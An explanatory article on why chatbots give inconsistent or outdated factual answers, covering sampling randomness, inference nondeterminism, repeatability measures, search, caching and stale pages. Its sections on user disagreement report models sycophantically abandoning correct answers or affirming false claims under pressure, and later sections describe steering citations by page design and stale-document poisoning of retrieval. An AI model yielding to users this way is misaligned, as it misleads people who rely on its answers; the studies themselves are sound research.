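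The six models were small, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The main test covered only four kinds of fact, but in a further test with 18 kinds, the probe averaged 0.82 on a kind it had not seen in training. Nobody has shown that the probe works on today's largest models or on facts such as album counts. Using it also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

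The probe is meant to detect facts that changed after the training cutoff. Hossain and colleagues tried to build a detector for cases where the model has already stored the new answer but still gives the old one. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

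## Different answers when the facts have not changed

A model whose memory contains both "four" and "five" for the band's album count can give either answer to the same question on the same day. Chance, the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the user's reaction and the model version can all change the answer, even when the facts stay the same and the chatbot does not run a search. Search results add further variation.

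### Random choice among likely words

The software that runs a model usually picks the next word by a weighted draw, so a word with a probability of 30 percent comes up about 30 percent of the time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest words. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

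new probability of a word = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

Suppose a model with an August 2026 cutoff gives "four" a probability of 70 percent and "five" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change, and two people who ask the question will get different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises "four" to 84 percent (0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)), and the two people will disagree about 26 percent of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so everyone gets the same wrong answer, "four".

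Makers keep some randomness because text made only of the most likely words tends to be repetitive. This does little harm for most well-known facts. A model that gives "Au" nearly all of the probability will name the right symbol for gold at any ordinary temperature. The risk is greatest when the model has learned conflicting answers or very little about a fact, as with the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Each word drawn also affects the text that follows. If the software draws "four", the model predicts text that fits "four" and may go on to list four titles.

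### Small numerical differences on shared servers

At a temperature of zero, the same question should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

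A server processes questions from many users together, in a batch, and the software divides up the additions in each calculation differently for small and large batches. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the rounding in one person's answer, although nothing those people wrote gets into it. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will compute exactly the same results.

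To measure the effect, the company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 words and word fragments. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a speed test on a smaller model.

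Both birthplaces are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The company counted 80 different texts but did not check them for contradictions, so the count does not measure how often the facts differed. Rounding changes a word directly only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. It could change the album count from "four" to "five" if each had a probability close to 50 percent, but this would be very unlikely if the split were 70 to 30. In an ordinary chat app, where the temperature is normally above zero, the weighted draw causes much more variation than rounding does.

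### Measuring repeatability

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a model that gets 80 percent of questions right every time from one that gets every question right 80 percent of the time. Researchers therefore ask each question several times and report three measures:

- **pass@1** is the probability that one try is correct.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k tries is correct.
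- **pass^k** is the probability that all k tries are correct.

If a model answers a question n times and c of the answers are correct, pass@1 is c/n. The other two come from counting the ways to pick k of the n tries, written C(n, k):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If a model is right on 5 of 6 tries, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries. Every one includes a correct answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only 5 of the 15 have four correct answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

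| Correct tries out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The right measure depends on the use. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date usually asks once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so pass@1 is closer to their situation. Pass^k suits a business that needs the same question answered correctly for every customer.

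### Easy tasks, many tries

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to 18 recent models. They wrote 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of a picture but require the same skill. Every model tried every task six times, without search or other tools.

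The strictest score multiplies the pass^4 values of the four tasks in a family. It is the probability that sixteen tries, four on each task, are all correct. A single wrong answer lowers it a lot. If a model gets three of the tasks right on all six tries and the fourth right on five of six, 23 of its 24 answers are correct, but the family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.33.

On single tries, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When every try and every variant had to be right, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 68.7 percent to 18.6. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from inconsistency, meaning tasks that a model got right on only some of its six tries. The other half came from tasks that it failed on all six.

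These percentages are weak evidence of how models handle factual questions. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors in reading a picture, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Only three of the 136 families test whether a model recognises that something never happened or doesn't exist. The exam allows no search and has few questions about facts, so it measures how reliably a model repeats a simple task rather than how much it knows. It also exaggerates everyday failure rates, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it. People solved 90.8 percent of the original tasks in a single attempt, and the researchers did not ask them to repeat any.

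### The same question ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals, each proposing that one thing affects another, and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They repeated the identical prompt ten times for each hypothesis and counted an answer as right if it matched the result in the article. They ran the test on GPT-3.5 in 2024 and on GPT-5 mini in 2025.

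| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of right answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses with ten right answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with a mixture | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In the terms above, the first row is pass@1 and the second is pass^10. The paper's summary calls consistency poor because more than a quarter of the hypotheses in 2025 received at least one wrong answer. But about half of these hypotheses received ten wrong answers, which is consistent. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 13.2 percent of the hypotheses. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls several that received five answers of "true" and five of "false".

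Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat a question and compare the answers. That would have exposed the hypotheses on which ChatGPT gave mixed answers, but not those it got wrong all ten times, which were slightly more numerous in 2025. ChatGPT probably got these wrong because it strongly tends to answer "true". In 2025, it was right only 16.4 percent of the time when the research had not supported a hypothesis.

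The 13.2 percent doesn't apply to ordinary factual questions, because predicting the result of a study is harder than recalling who wrote a song, and neither model is current. The share of mixed answers fell by a third between the two rounds, while the share of hypotheses with ten wrong answers stayed the same. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared smaller and larger models.

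### Wording and language

People rarely repeat a question word for word, and a model computes its probabilities from the exact text, so rewording a question can change the answer. In the Vietnamese address tests in the previous section, adding "as of" and a date made some models switch from the old province to the new one almost every time.

Less meaningful changes to a task can also affect whether a model gets it right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, failing one task in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, even though all four required the same skill. In one family about spatial arrangement, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three only 11 times in total. Chance can't explain this, because models from different companies failed the same variant. However, some variants change the picture or the right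 answer, not just the wording, so part of the effect may be that one variant is harder.

The language of a question can also change the answer, even when the facts are the same. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London tested up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a reprinted UN News report. The models averaged 88.6 percent correct in English, 83.6 in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 in Urdu and 78.3 in Swahili. If the questions were the same throughout, at least one answer in ten went from right to wrong when the language changed from English to Swahili.

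### Earlier conversation and stored details

A post on John D. Cook's blog describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question: whether a program that uses OpenAI's models can request more reasoning. One got "no", and the other got "yes" and the name of the tool to use. The post suggests the difference may have come from the wording, the users' personal instructions or their earlier conversations, but doesn't settle on a cause. Each colleague got only one answer, so chance can't be ruled out either.

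Earlier conversation can affect an answer because the model predicts each reply from all the text so far, including its own previous answers. If a user mentions in passing that the band has made six albums, that number becomes part of the text the model uses to predict every later reply. Many chatbots also store details about a user or let the user write standing instructions, and the software adds these to the text before the model processes a new question. Two people who type the same question may therefore be giving the model quite different text.

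The campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with invented personas and found that ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, responded differently to different personas, as The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reported. Grok gave climate denial content to a user who appeared to distrust science. ChatGPT recommended some climate sceptics too, but with a warning, according to Radio Free (2025), while Meta AI recommended similar sources to both personas. A chatbot has more room to adapt to the user when choosing whom to recommend than when stating a fact, so this is weaker evidence about questions with one right answer.

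False statements can also build up during a long conversation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems* that single-question tests can miss this. Their evidence is a pilot in which language models graded 27 conversations with invented users.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations that repeated false statements. University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which the researchers attribute to the models having less training data on them. Some models accepted a statement, rejected it and then accepted it again within one conversation,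 so a user's answer depended on where they stopped reading. The newest of the seven models dates from early 2025, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

### When the user disagrees

A chatbot may change its answer simply because the user expresses doubt. Researchers call the tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which the question "Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon a correct answer on 10 to 80 percent of items, depending on the model and the wording.

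Many researchers trace this to a model's later training as an assistant. Companies train models on people's judgments of which reply is better, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. That can't be the whole cause, because small models without this training also abandon their answers about half the time when challenged, according to a finding cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The paper adds that whether a model changes its answer depends on how much weight it gives the user's claim and how confident it was in its original answer. On that account, a model that is 95 percent confident of "four" should be harder to sway than one divided 70 to 30 between two answers.

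In a study by UNESCO and University College London, researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions that the models had answered correctly. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, then supplied fabricated evidence. Every model changed some answers, and some denied that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. Global Issues doesn't give the share of all correct answers that changed, so the result can't be compared with the earlier range of 10 to 80 percent.

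#### Does asking again help?

Disagreement is useful when it leads a model to correct a wrong answer, but the evidence conflicts on how often this happens. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no new information made models abandon correct short answers but did not make them fix wrong ones. In the Arizona study, however, four of the seven models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) offers a partial explanation. When researchers cut a model's reply too short for it to finish reasoning, giving in to a challenge and correcting an error looked like one general tendency to change the answer. When the model had enough room to reason, the two tendencies were distinct, and correction became the larger effect.

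The type of question probably matters too. A model can recheck a sum by working through it again. But if it has no memory of a fifth album, it can't find one by reasoning, so changing its answer from "four" to "five" after "Are you sure?" would be a lucky guess.

Even a model that corrects errors more readily than it caves can lose accuracy, because a good model has few errors to correct. If a is the share of first answers that are right, a challenge to every answer helps only when:

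(1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected > a × share of right answers abandoned

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the user responds to every answer with "Are you sure?" If the model abandons 10 percent of its right answers, it loses 9. If it also corrects 60 percent of its wrong ones, it gains 6, and the total falls to 87. To break even, it would have to correct nine of its ten errors. Challenging only the answers that look doubtful is more likely to improve the total.

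#### Do newer models give way less?

Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at resisting false claims from users. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o resisted repeated false statements better than the older GPT-3.5. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, rejected all eleven myths they were given, even when the user appeared to believe them firmly. But common vaccine myths are easier to reject because the training data contains many rebuttals of them, and the study did not include older models for comparison.

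However, DeepSeek-R1, the newest model in the Arizona study, scored as the easiest to persuade, although the researchers attributed this mostly to sarcastic replies that they couldn't reliably interpret. All 15 models in the climate study gave way at least sometimes, even though the subject is well known. Newer models may well give way less often, but a user still can't treat a reversal as evidence that the first answer was wrong.

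A user's view can also affect the first answer if the question includes it. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) took factual questions from real search queries and added a false belief. All three models it tested gave some wrong answers that matched the belief. Instructing one of them, Qwen, not to be sycophantic raised its share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points. A question that leaves the belief out, such as "How many studio albums have they made?", is safer than "They've made four studio albums, haven't they?"

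### A different model under the same name

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini replace the underlying models every few months and offer the new ones under the same names. When Cicek and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2025, it ran on a different model from the one they had tested a year before. Published test results go out of date for the same reason, so Stanford researchers have studied how long findings about language models last.

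Even a request that names a specific model may go to a different one. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it before the tests and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A business whose product used the older model could have started getting different answers without changing its own software.

To save time and money, a service can also send some questions to a smaller model or allow less reasoning for them. *Humanity's First Exam* tested models with different amounts of reasoning. With the low setting instead of the highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on single tries fell from 91.7 to 79.3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fell only from 97.8 to 94.9 percent, but its score for getting every try and variant right fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well on both settings. The tasks were mostly visual or logical,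 and extra reasoning may help less with a fact that the model either remembers or doesn't.

Replacing a chatbot's model can change its answers even when the science has not changed. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that the third version of Grok was promoting fringe climate views in a way that earlier versions had not, according to the climate scientist Andrew Dessler. When a reporter asked Grok about the shift, it replied that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral". That may be true, but Grok's reply is poor evidence of what xAI did, because Grok produced it the same way as its other answers, by predicting likely text.

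## How searching databases and web pages changes the answer

A chatbot that searches can give different answers on different days, even if its model hasn't changed, because any stage of the process can vary. The model first determines whether to search and, if so, writes a query. The search software matches the query against an index, ranks the matches and fetches some of the pages. The model then uses selected passages to write an answer with citations.

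### What search adds

*FreshLLMs* is an early study of how much searching helps. In April 2023, the researchers tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, on 500 FreshQA questions. The model answered each question once from memory and once with their method, FreshPrompt, which sends the question to Google word for word. FreshPrompt then gives the model up to ten results, sorted from oldest to newest, and five worked examples of finding the most current answer in such a list. Under strict scoring, an answer counted as correct only if every claim in it was true and up to date.

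| Type of question | GPT-4 from memory | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

The gain was largest for slow-changing facts, such as the number of models Tesla sells. GPT-4 still failed two in five questions about fast-changing facts, even when given the search results. The model is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

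### Deciding whether to search

FreshPrompt searched for every question, but current chatbots often let the model choose whether to search, because searching takes time and money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as extra searches that add too few correct answers to justify their cost. That threshold depends on the use, so a chatbot can stop searching early in a casual chat, while a medical diagnosis may justify many more searches.

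Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT searched the web on 14 percent of them and Claude on 83 percent. The share of prompts that lead to a search has also risen over time, so a chatbot that answered from memory last year may look up the same fact today.

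Even a single model is not consistent about whether it searches for a given question. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about US home internet service to AI search engines every day for 90 days. They later sent the questions again in a way that revealed the searches. For questions where OpenAI's model did not search in the later run, 17 percent of its earlier answers had citations, so it had apparently searched on some days.

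#### What the decision depends on

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* tested whether models search when a fact is likely to have changed. The researchers built EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from real users of an AI chat assistant. Linguists marked whether each question's answer changes over time. The researchers put 400 of the questions to GPT-4o on its website, half with changing answers and half with stable ones, and recorded whether it searched.

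The linguists' labels correlated with GPT-4o's decisions at 0.66, and the predictions of a small program trained on those labels correlated at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Measures of a model's uncertainty about its answer reached 0.36 at most. This is encouraging, because a model that searched only when its uncertainty was high would miss the outdated answers it gives with low uncertainty.

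The small program sorted the questions better than general models did, scoring 0.906 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, against 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for random guessing. But one of its typical errors was to treat facts about living people as settled. For example, it marked "How many works has Stephen King written?" as a question whose answer doesn't change. A chatbot that made the same mistake about a band's album count would skip the search and answer from memory.

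The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) looked at questions meant to lie outside the models' knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98 to 99 percent of the questions that contained a time cue, such as "2025" or "recent", but for only 77 to 82 percent of those without one. Mistral Small, which rarely searched, did so for 34 percent of questions with a cue and 2 percent of those without. Adding "as of today" to "How many studio albums have they made?" gives the question such a cue.

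The right decision can also depend on the circumstances, since some facts, such as which country leads the Olympic medal table, change quickly only at certain times. Piryani and colleagues tested whether models take this into account, using RecencyQA, their collection of 4,031 questions. For each question about such a fact, they wrote two short descriptions of the situation, each matching a different point on their twelve-step scale.

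Gemma 3, the best of the six models tested, chose the right step for 52 percent of all questions when given worked examples. On the questions with a varying rate, it was right 47 percent of the time for one description and 45 percent for the other, but right for both only 14.8 percent of the time. If the two results had been independent, that last figure would have been about 21 percent (0.47 × 0.45), which suggests that the model often used the same rate for both descriptions. However, Gemma 3 is small by current standards.

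### Writing the query

FreshPrompt used the user's words as the query, but current chatbots usually write new ones. In the study by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT split a question into about four short queries, which kept 43 percent of the question's words. Of these queries, 23 percent added the current year and 28 percent added a brand the user hadn't mentioned. Gemini wrote roughly three queries that stayed closer to the question, and only 2 percent of them added a year.

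The queries also varied from one run to the next. Chen and Koudas measured the overlap between two runs by dividing the number of queries they shared by the total number of distinct queries across both. For two runs of ChatGPT on the same day, the average overlap was 2.7 percent. The overlap in cited pages was 15 percent.

When asked about the band, the chatbot might search for "discography" in one run and find the old magazine page, then search for "new album 2026" in another and find a report of the release. Both queries are sensible, and the user sees neither unless the chatbot displays them.

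### Matching against an index

A search engine answers a query from an index rather than the live web. The index is built from copies of pages that a program called a crawler collected earlier. A page published this morning can't appear in the results until the crawler has visited it, and the index still lists an edited page by its old text until the next visit. With a database there is also an earlier delay, because somebody has to enter the new record before a search can find it.

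Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured how a change in the index alone affects answers. The experiment kept the model, the instructions and the search method the same, but enlarged the searchable collection of web pages from one part to seven. The model answered 400 questions twice with each version. Repeating the questions was necessary because answers also vary by chance:

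effect of the index = disagreement between the two versions − disagreement between repeats on one version

The figures were 21.1 percent and 10.9 percent, so the larger index added about 10 percentage points of disagreement. Someone who compared a single answer from each version would have attributed about twice as much change to the index as it caused.

For 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large one. Asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it switched from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*, which is a different ship. A question about the top three in the Grand National, a British horse race, didn't mention a year, and the model switched from the 2013 race to the 2019 race. In another case, it answered "unknown" with the small index and gave the expected answer, the name of an actress, with the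 large one.

Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because gains and losses largely cancelled out and many changes were from one unaccepted answer to another. A company that checked only the average score would have missed most of these changes. The effect was smaller in a second test on trivia questions, with 5 such switches in 200. A sevenfold enlargement is also much bigger than the change an index would normally undergo overnight.

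### Ranking and selection

The search software ranks the matching pages, and the ranking largely determines which ones shape the answer. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44 percent of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5 percent of those in positions 11 to 20. A page that slips from first place to below tenth can therefore drop out of the answer, even though it is unchanged and still in the index.

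A user can't easily reproduce this ranking. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97 percent were not in Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Someone who checks an answer by searching Google will mostly see different pages, though often from the same websites.

The model usually receives only selected passages. In *FreshLLMs*, GPT-4 scored 61.4 percent with one search result, 75.6 percent with ten and 77.6 percent with fifteen. An answer based on one result depends on whether that result is current, but the model may detect conflicts when it has several to compare.

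Publishers also write pages so that chatbots will find and cite them. Chen and Koudas found that among pages on the same website, those with titles and paragraphs close to the questions people ask got more citations. A company can use this to make accurate product information easier to find, but someone who wants to spread a falsehood can use it too. A page written this way can change a chatbot's answer within days, even if the fact, the model and the older sources stay the same.

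### Fetching and reading the page

After choosing a page, the chatbot's software may fetch it from the website or use a copy saved from an earlier visit. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested how old such copies can be. They set up web pages that each contained a secret code, asked AI services about them, then changed the pages and asked again. The codes showed which version of a page an answer came from, and the websites' logs showed whether the service had fetched the page again.

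OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes. Anthropic's and xAI's could keep using the old version of a page for a day or more. After OpenAI's software had fetched the new version, about 60 percent of its follow-up answers still gave the old content, and the researchers could only guess why. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another, so a user can receive an old copy of a page the first time they ask about it.

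The results were similar on public websites. The researchers asked for the current value of counters that only go up, so they could calculate how old each answer was. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. These tests used the companies' services for programmers and supplied the exact address of the page, so they don't measure delays in finding a page. The ChatGPT and Claude consumer apps also shared stored pages between users. Company practices can change quickly. Halfway through the study, Anthropic's service began fetching fresh copies of some pages whose owners had marked them as not to be stored.

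A source can also disappear from an answer if its website asks automated visitors to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Anthropic's software read this file before fetching pages, while OpenAI's and xAI's did not follow it, so a site that adds a block could vanish from Claude's answers but remain in ChatGPT's. A temporary failure can have a similar effect. When a test page failed and then recovered, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for the whole test period, up to about 11 hours.

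Sometimes the software fetches a page but misses part of it. None of the services read text that a page loads through JavaScript, the programming language many websites use to fill in their content. If the music database loaded its album list that way, the model would receive none of the five albums a person would see on the page. xAI's service also read only the first half megabyte of a long page, without notifying the user.

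### Writing the answer and citing sources

Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages, the question and its own memory. The order of the passages can also matter. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60 percent of its answers when that source came first and in 43 percent when it came last. Position made no clear difference for Gemini's model.

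An answer can cite pages that the search found and still include statements that didn't come from them. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited in the later runs were among its own search results. Yet in 46 percent of the cases where it named a brand that the user hadn't mentioned, none of the cited pages mentioned that brand. Some of those names probably came from memory, so an answer with citations can still contain outdated information that the search didn't correct.

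### The fifth album on three days

The band's fifth album came out on 10 May, and the music database added it on 12 May. Suppose the chatbot searches for the band's discography whenever a user asks how many studio albums the band has made, and the search ranks the database above the old magazine page.

| Stage | 1 May | 11 May | 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Search | Search | Search |
| Query | Discography | Discography | Discography |
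| Index | Both pages list four | Both pages list four | Database lists five, magazine four |
| Top result | Database | Database | Database |
| Passage read | "Four" | "Four" | "Five" |
| Answer, citing the database | Four | Four | Five |
| Correct answer | Four | Five | Five |

An answer is faithful if its source supports it, and correct if it is true on the date in question. On 11 May the chatbot searches, finds the better source, reads it accurately and cites it, so its answer of "four" is faithful, but it is still incorrect.

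A different query, such as "new album 2026", could have found the release on 11 May if the crawler had already visited a news report about it. News reports often appear before database records.

On 20 May the right answer is available, but a failure at any of several stages can still produce "four". The citation can help identify which stage failed. If there is no citation, the chatbot may have answered from memory. If it cites the magazine page, the query or the ranking probably caused the error. If it cites the database, which now lists five, the software may have used a copy saved before 12 May, or the model may have answered from memory instead of using the page.

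The timing of the check matters too. Someone who reads the 11 May answer and opens the database two days later will see "five" and may conclude that the chatbot misread the page. Researchers who check citations have the same problem. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) excluded 25 of Google's AI-written summaries, containing 248 claims, because they were about things like the weather or school closures, and the cited pages could have changed after Google generated the summaries but before the researchers copied the pages.

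### Before and after a correction

If chatbots' answers follow their sources, publishing a correction should change the answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that is also developing a benchmark for chatbots, began testing this in February 2026. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

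Many answers improved after publication. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real, and all three then gave correct answers. Grok also stopped presenting an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real, and its new answer referred to Full Fact's article. This reference is good evidence that the article caused the change, because older sources could not have contained it.

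Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real, although Grok and another Gemini model used the published fact check to answer correctly. Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. It also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

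Full Fact also found an answer based on bad sources. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but added a claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. Its links went to fake news articles.

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also had no comparison group of false claims without a published fact check, and some answers might have improved anyway as other news coverage appeared. OpenAI objected that the test used its service for programmers rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. Google added that in its own retest on the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked the claims. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact checks were already online, so it can't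 show how Gemini would have answered before they appeared.

### How much the cited sources change

Several studies have repeated identical questions over days or weeks. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put the same 32 consumer questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity for about 45 days. The average overlap in cited sources from one day to the next was between 34 and 42 percent, depending on the subject. This measure divides the number of shared sources by the number of different sources in both lists combined, so an overlap of 35 percent means that about half of each list reappears if the lists are equally long.

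They then repeated the questions up to ten times within 24 hours. The overlap was 32 to 43 percent, almost the same as between days, so most of the daily turnover came from chance, not from new information on the web. Sielinski (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* by comparing the cited pages, which had mostly stayed the same while the citations changed. The first study's lead author has ties to the company Aurora Intelligence, and Sielinski works for another company, IQRush.

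Over longer periods, the engines' citations also change by more than chance. Chen and Koudas compared how often the engines cited different pages of the same website in successive two-week periods. Within one period, 63 to 67 percent of the variation between pages was repeatable. Between periods ten weeks apart, only 14 percent was shared for ChatGPT and 29 percent for Gemini. A difference in sources from one day to the next is therefore probably chance, but a difference over about two months may well reflect a changed index or ranking.

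How much the sources change also depends on the question. In *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), 12.5 percent of the pages found for background questions about a US election appeared on every sampled day, but none of the pages found for questions about recent stories did. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) sent identical requests to an AI research assistant on two dates. For one request, 21 of the 22 original references reappeared, but for another only 13 of 38 did.

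Answers change less than their sources, because different pages often contain the same fact. In Ning and Li's experiment, the two versions of the index shared an average of only 1.2 of their top eight documents, yet 79 percent of the answers agreed in meaning. For obscure subjects, searching can make answers more consistent. Chen and Koudas had ChatGPT's model rank little-known software companies repeatedly and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.36 when the model relied on memory and 0.59 when it searched.

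## What happens when the retrieved page is out of date

A search can return a stale document, a genuine page whose content no longer applies. The page does little extra harm if the model's memory is also out of date, but more if the model would have answered correctly without it.

Suppose a user asks about the band's albums in October 2026. The chatbot's model has an August 2026 cutoff and has learned that there are five, but the search returns only the old magazine page, which lists four. The model should ignore the page. On 20 May, however, a model with a December 2025 cutoff had learned of only four albums while the music database page listed five, so it should have followed the page. Neither always using the page nor always using what the model learned in training gives the right answer in both cases.

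Trusting the newest page often works, but it fails when that page is wrong or answers a different question. It also doesn't help when the only page found is old.

### A page's date and its period of validity

The date on a page shows when someone wrote or last edited it, which is different from its period of validity, the time during which its content is correct. A page from January 2023 reporting that *To the Lighthouse* had just entered the public domain in the United States is nearly four years old, but the novel is still in the public domain.

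A recent page can be wrong. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) use the example of who has won the most Grammy awards for Album of the Year. Until February 2024, sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied with four wins each. One misleading page repeats the old tie under a 2026 date, as if an unreliable website had republished it. Another page from 2026 correctly reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, but that doesn't answer the question. A model that simply picked a page from 2026 could answer incorrectly using either one.

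Whether a page is stale also depends on the date the question is about. The magazine page still gives the right total for the end of 2025. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) applies the same distinction to formal amendments, where a new rule takes effect on a stated date and the old one remains the correct answer for earlier dates.

Pages often have a date, but writers rarely say when the content will stop being true because they usually can't know. Whoever wrote the magazine page couldn't have known to add "valid until 9 May 2026".

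### Stale-document poisoning

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals, cases where official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Each reversal has a question, a current answer, an answer that used to be correct, and a very short document supporting each answer. Each document gives a year and a recommendation taken from an official source.

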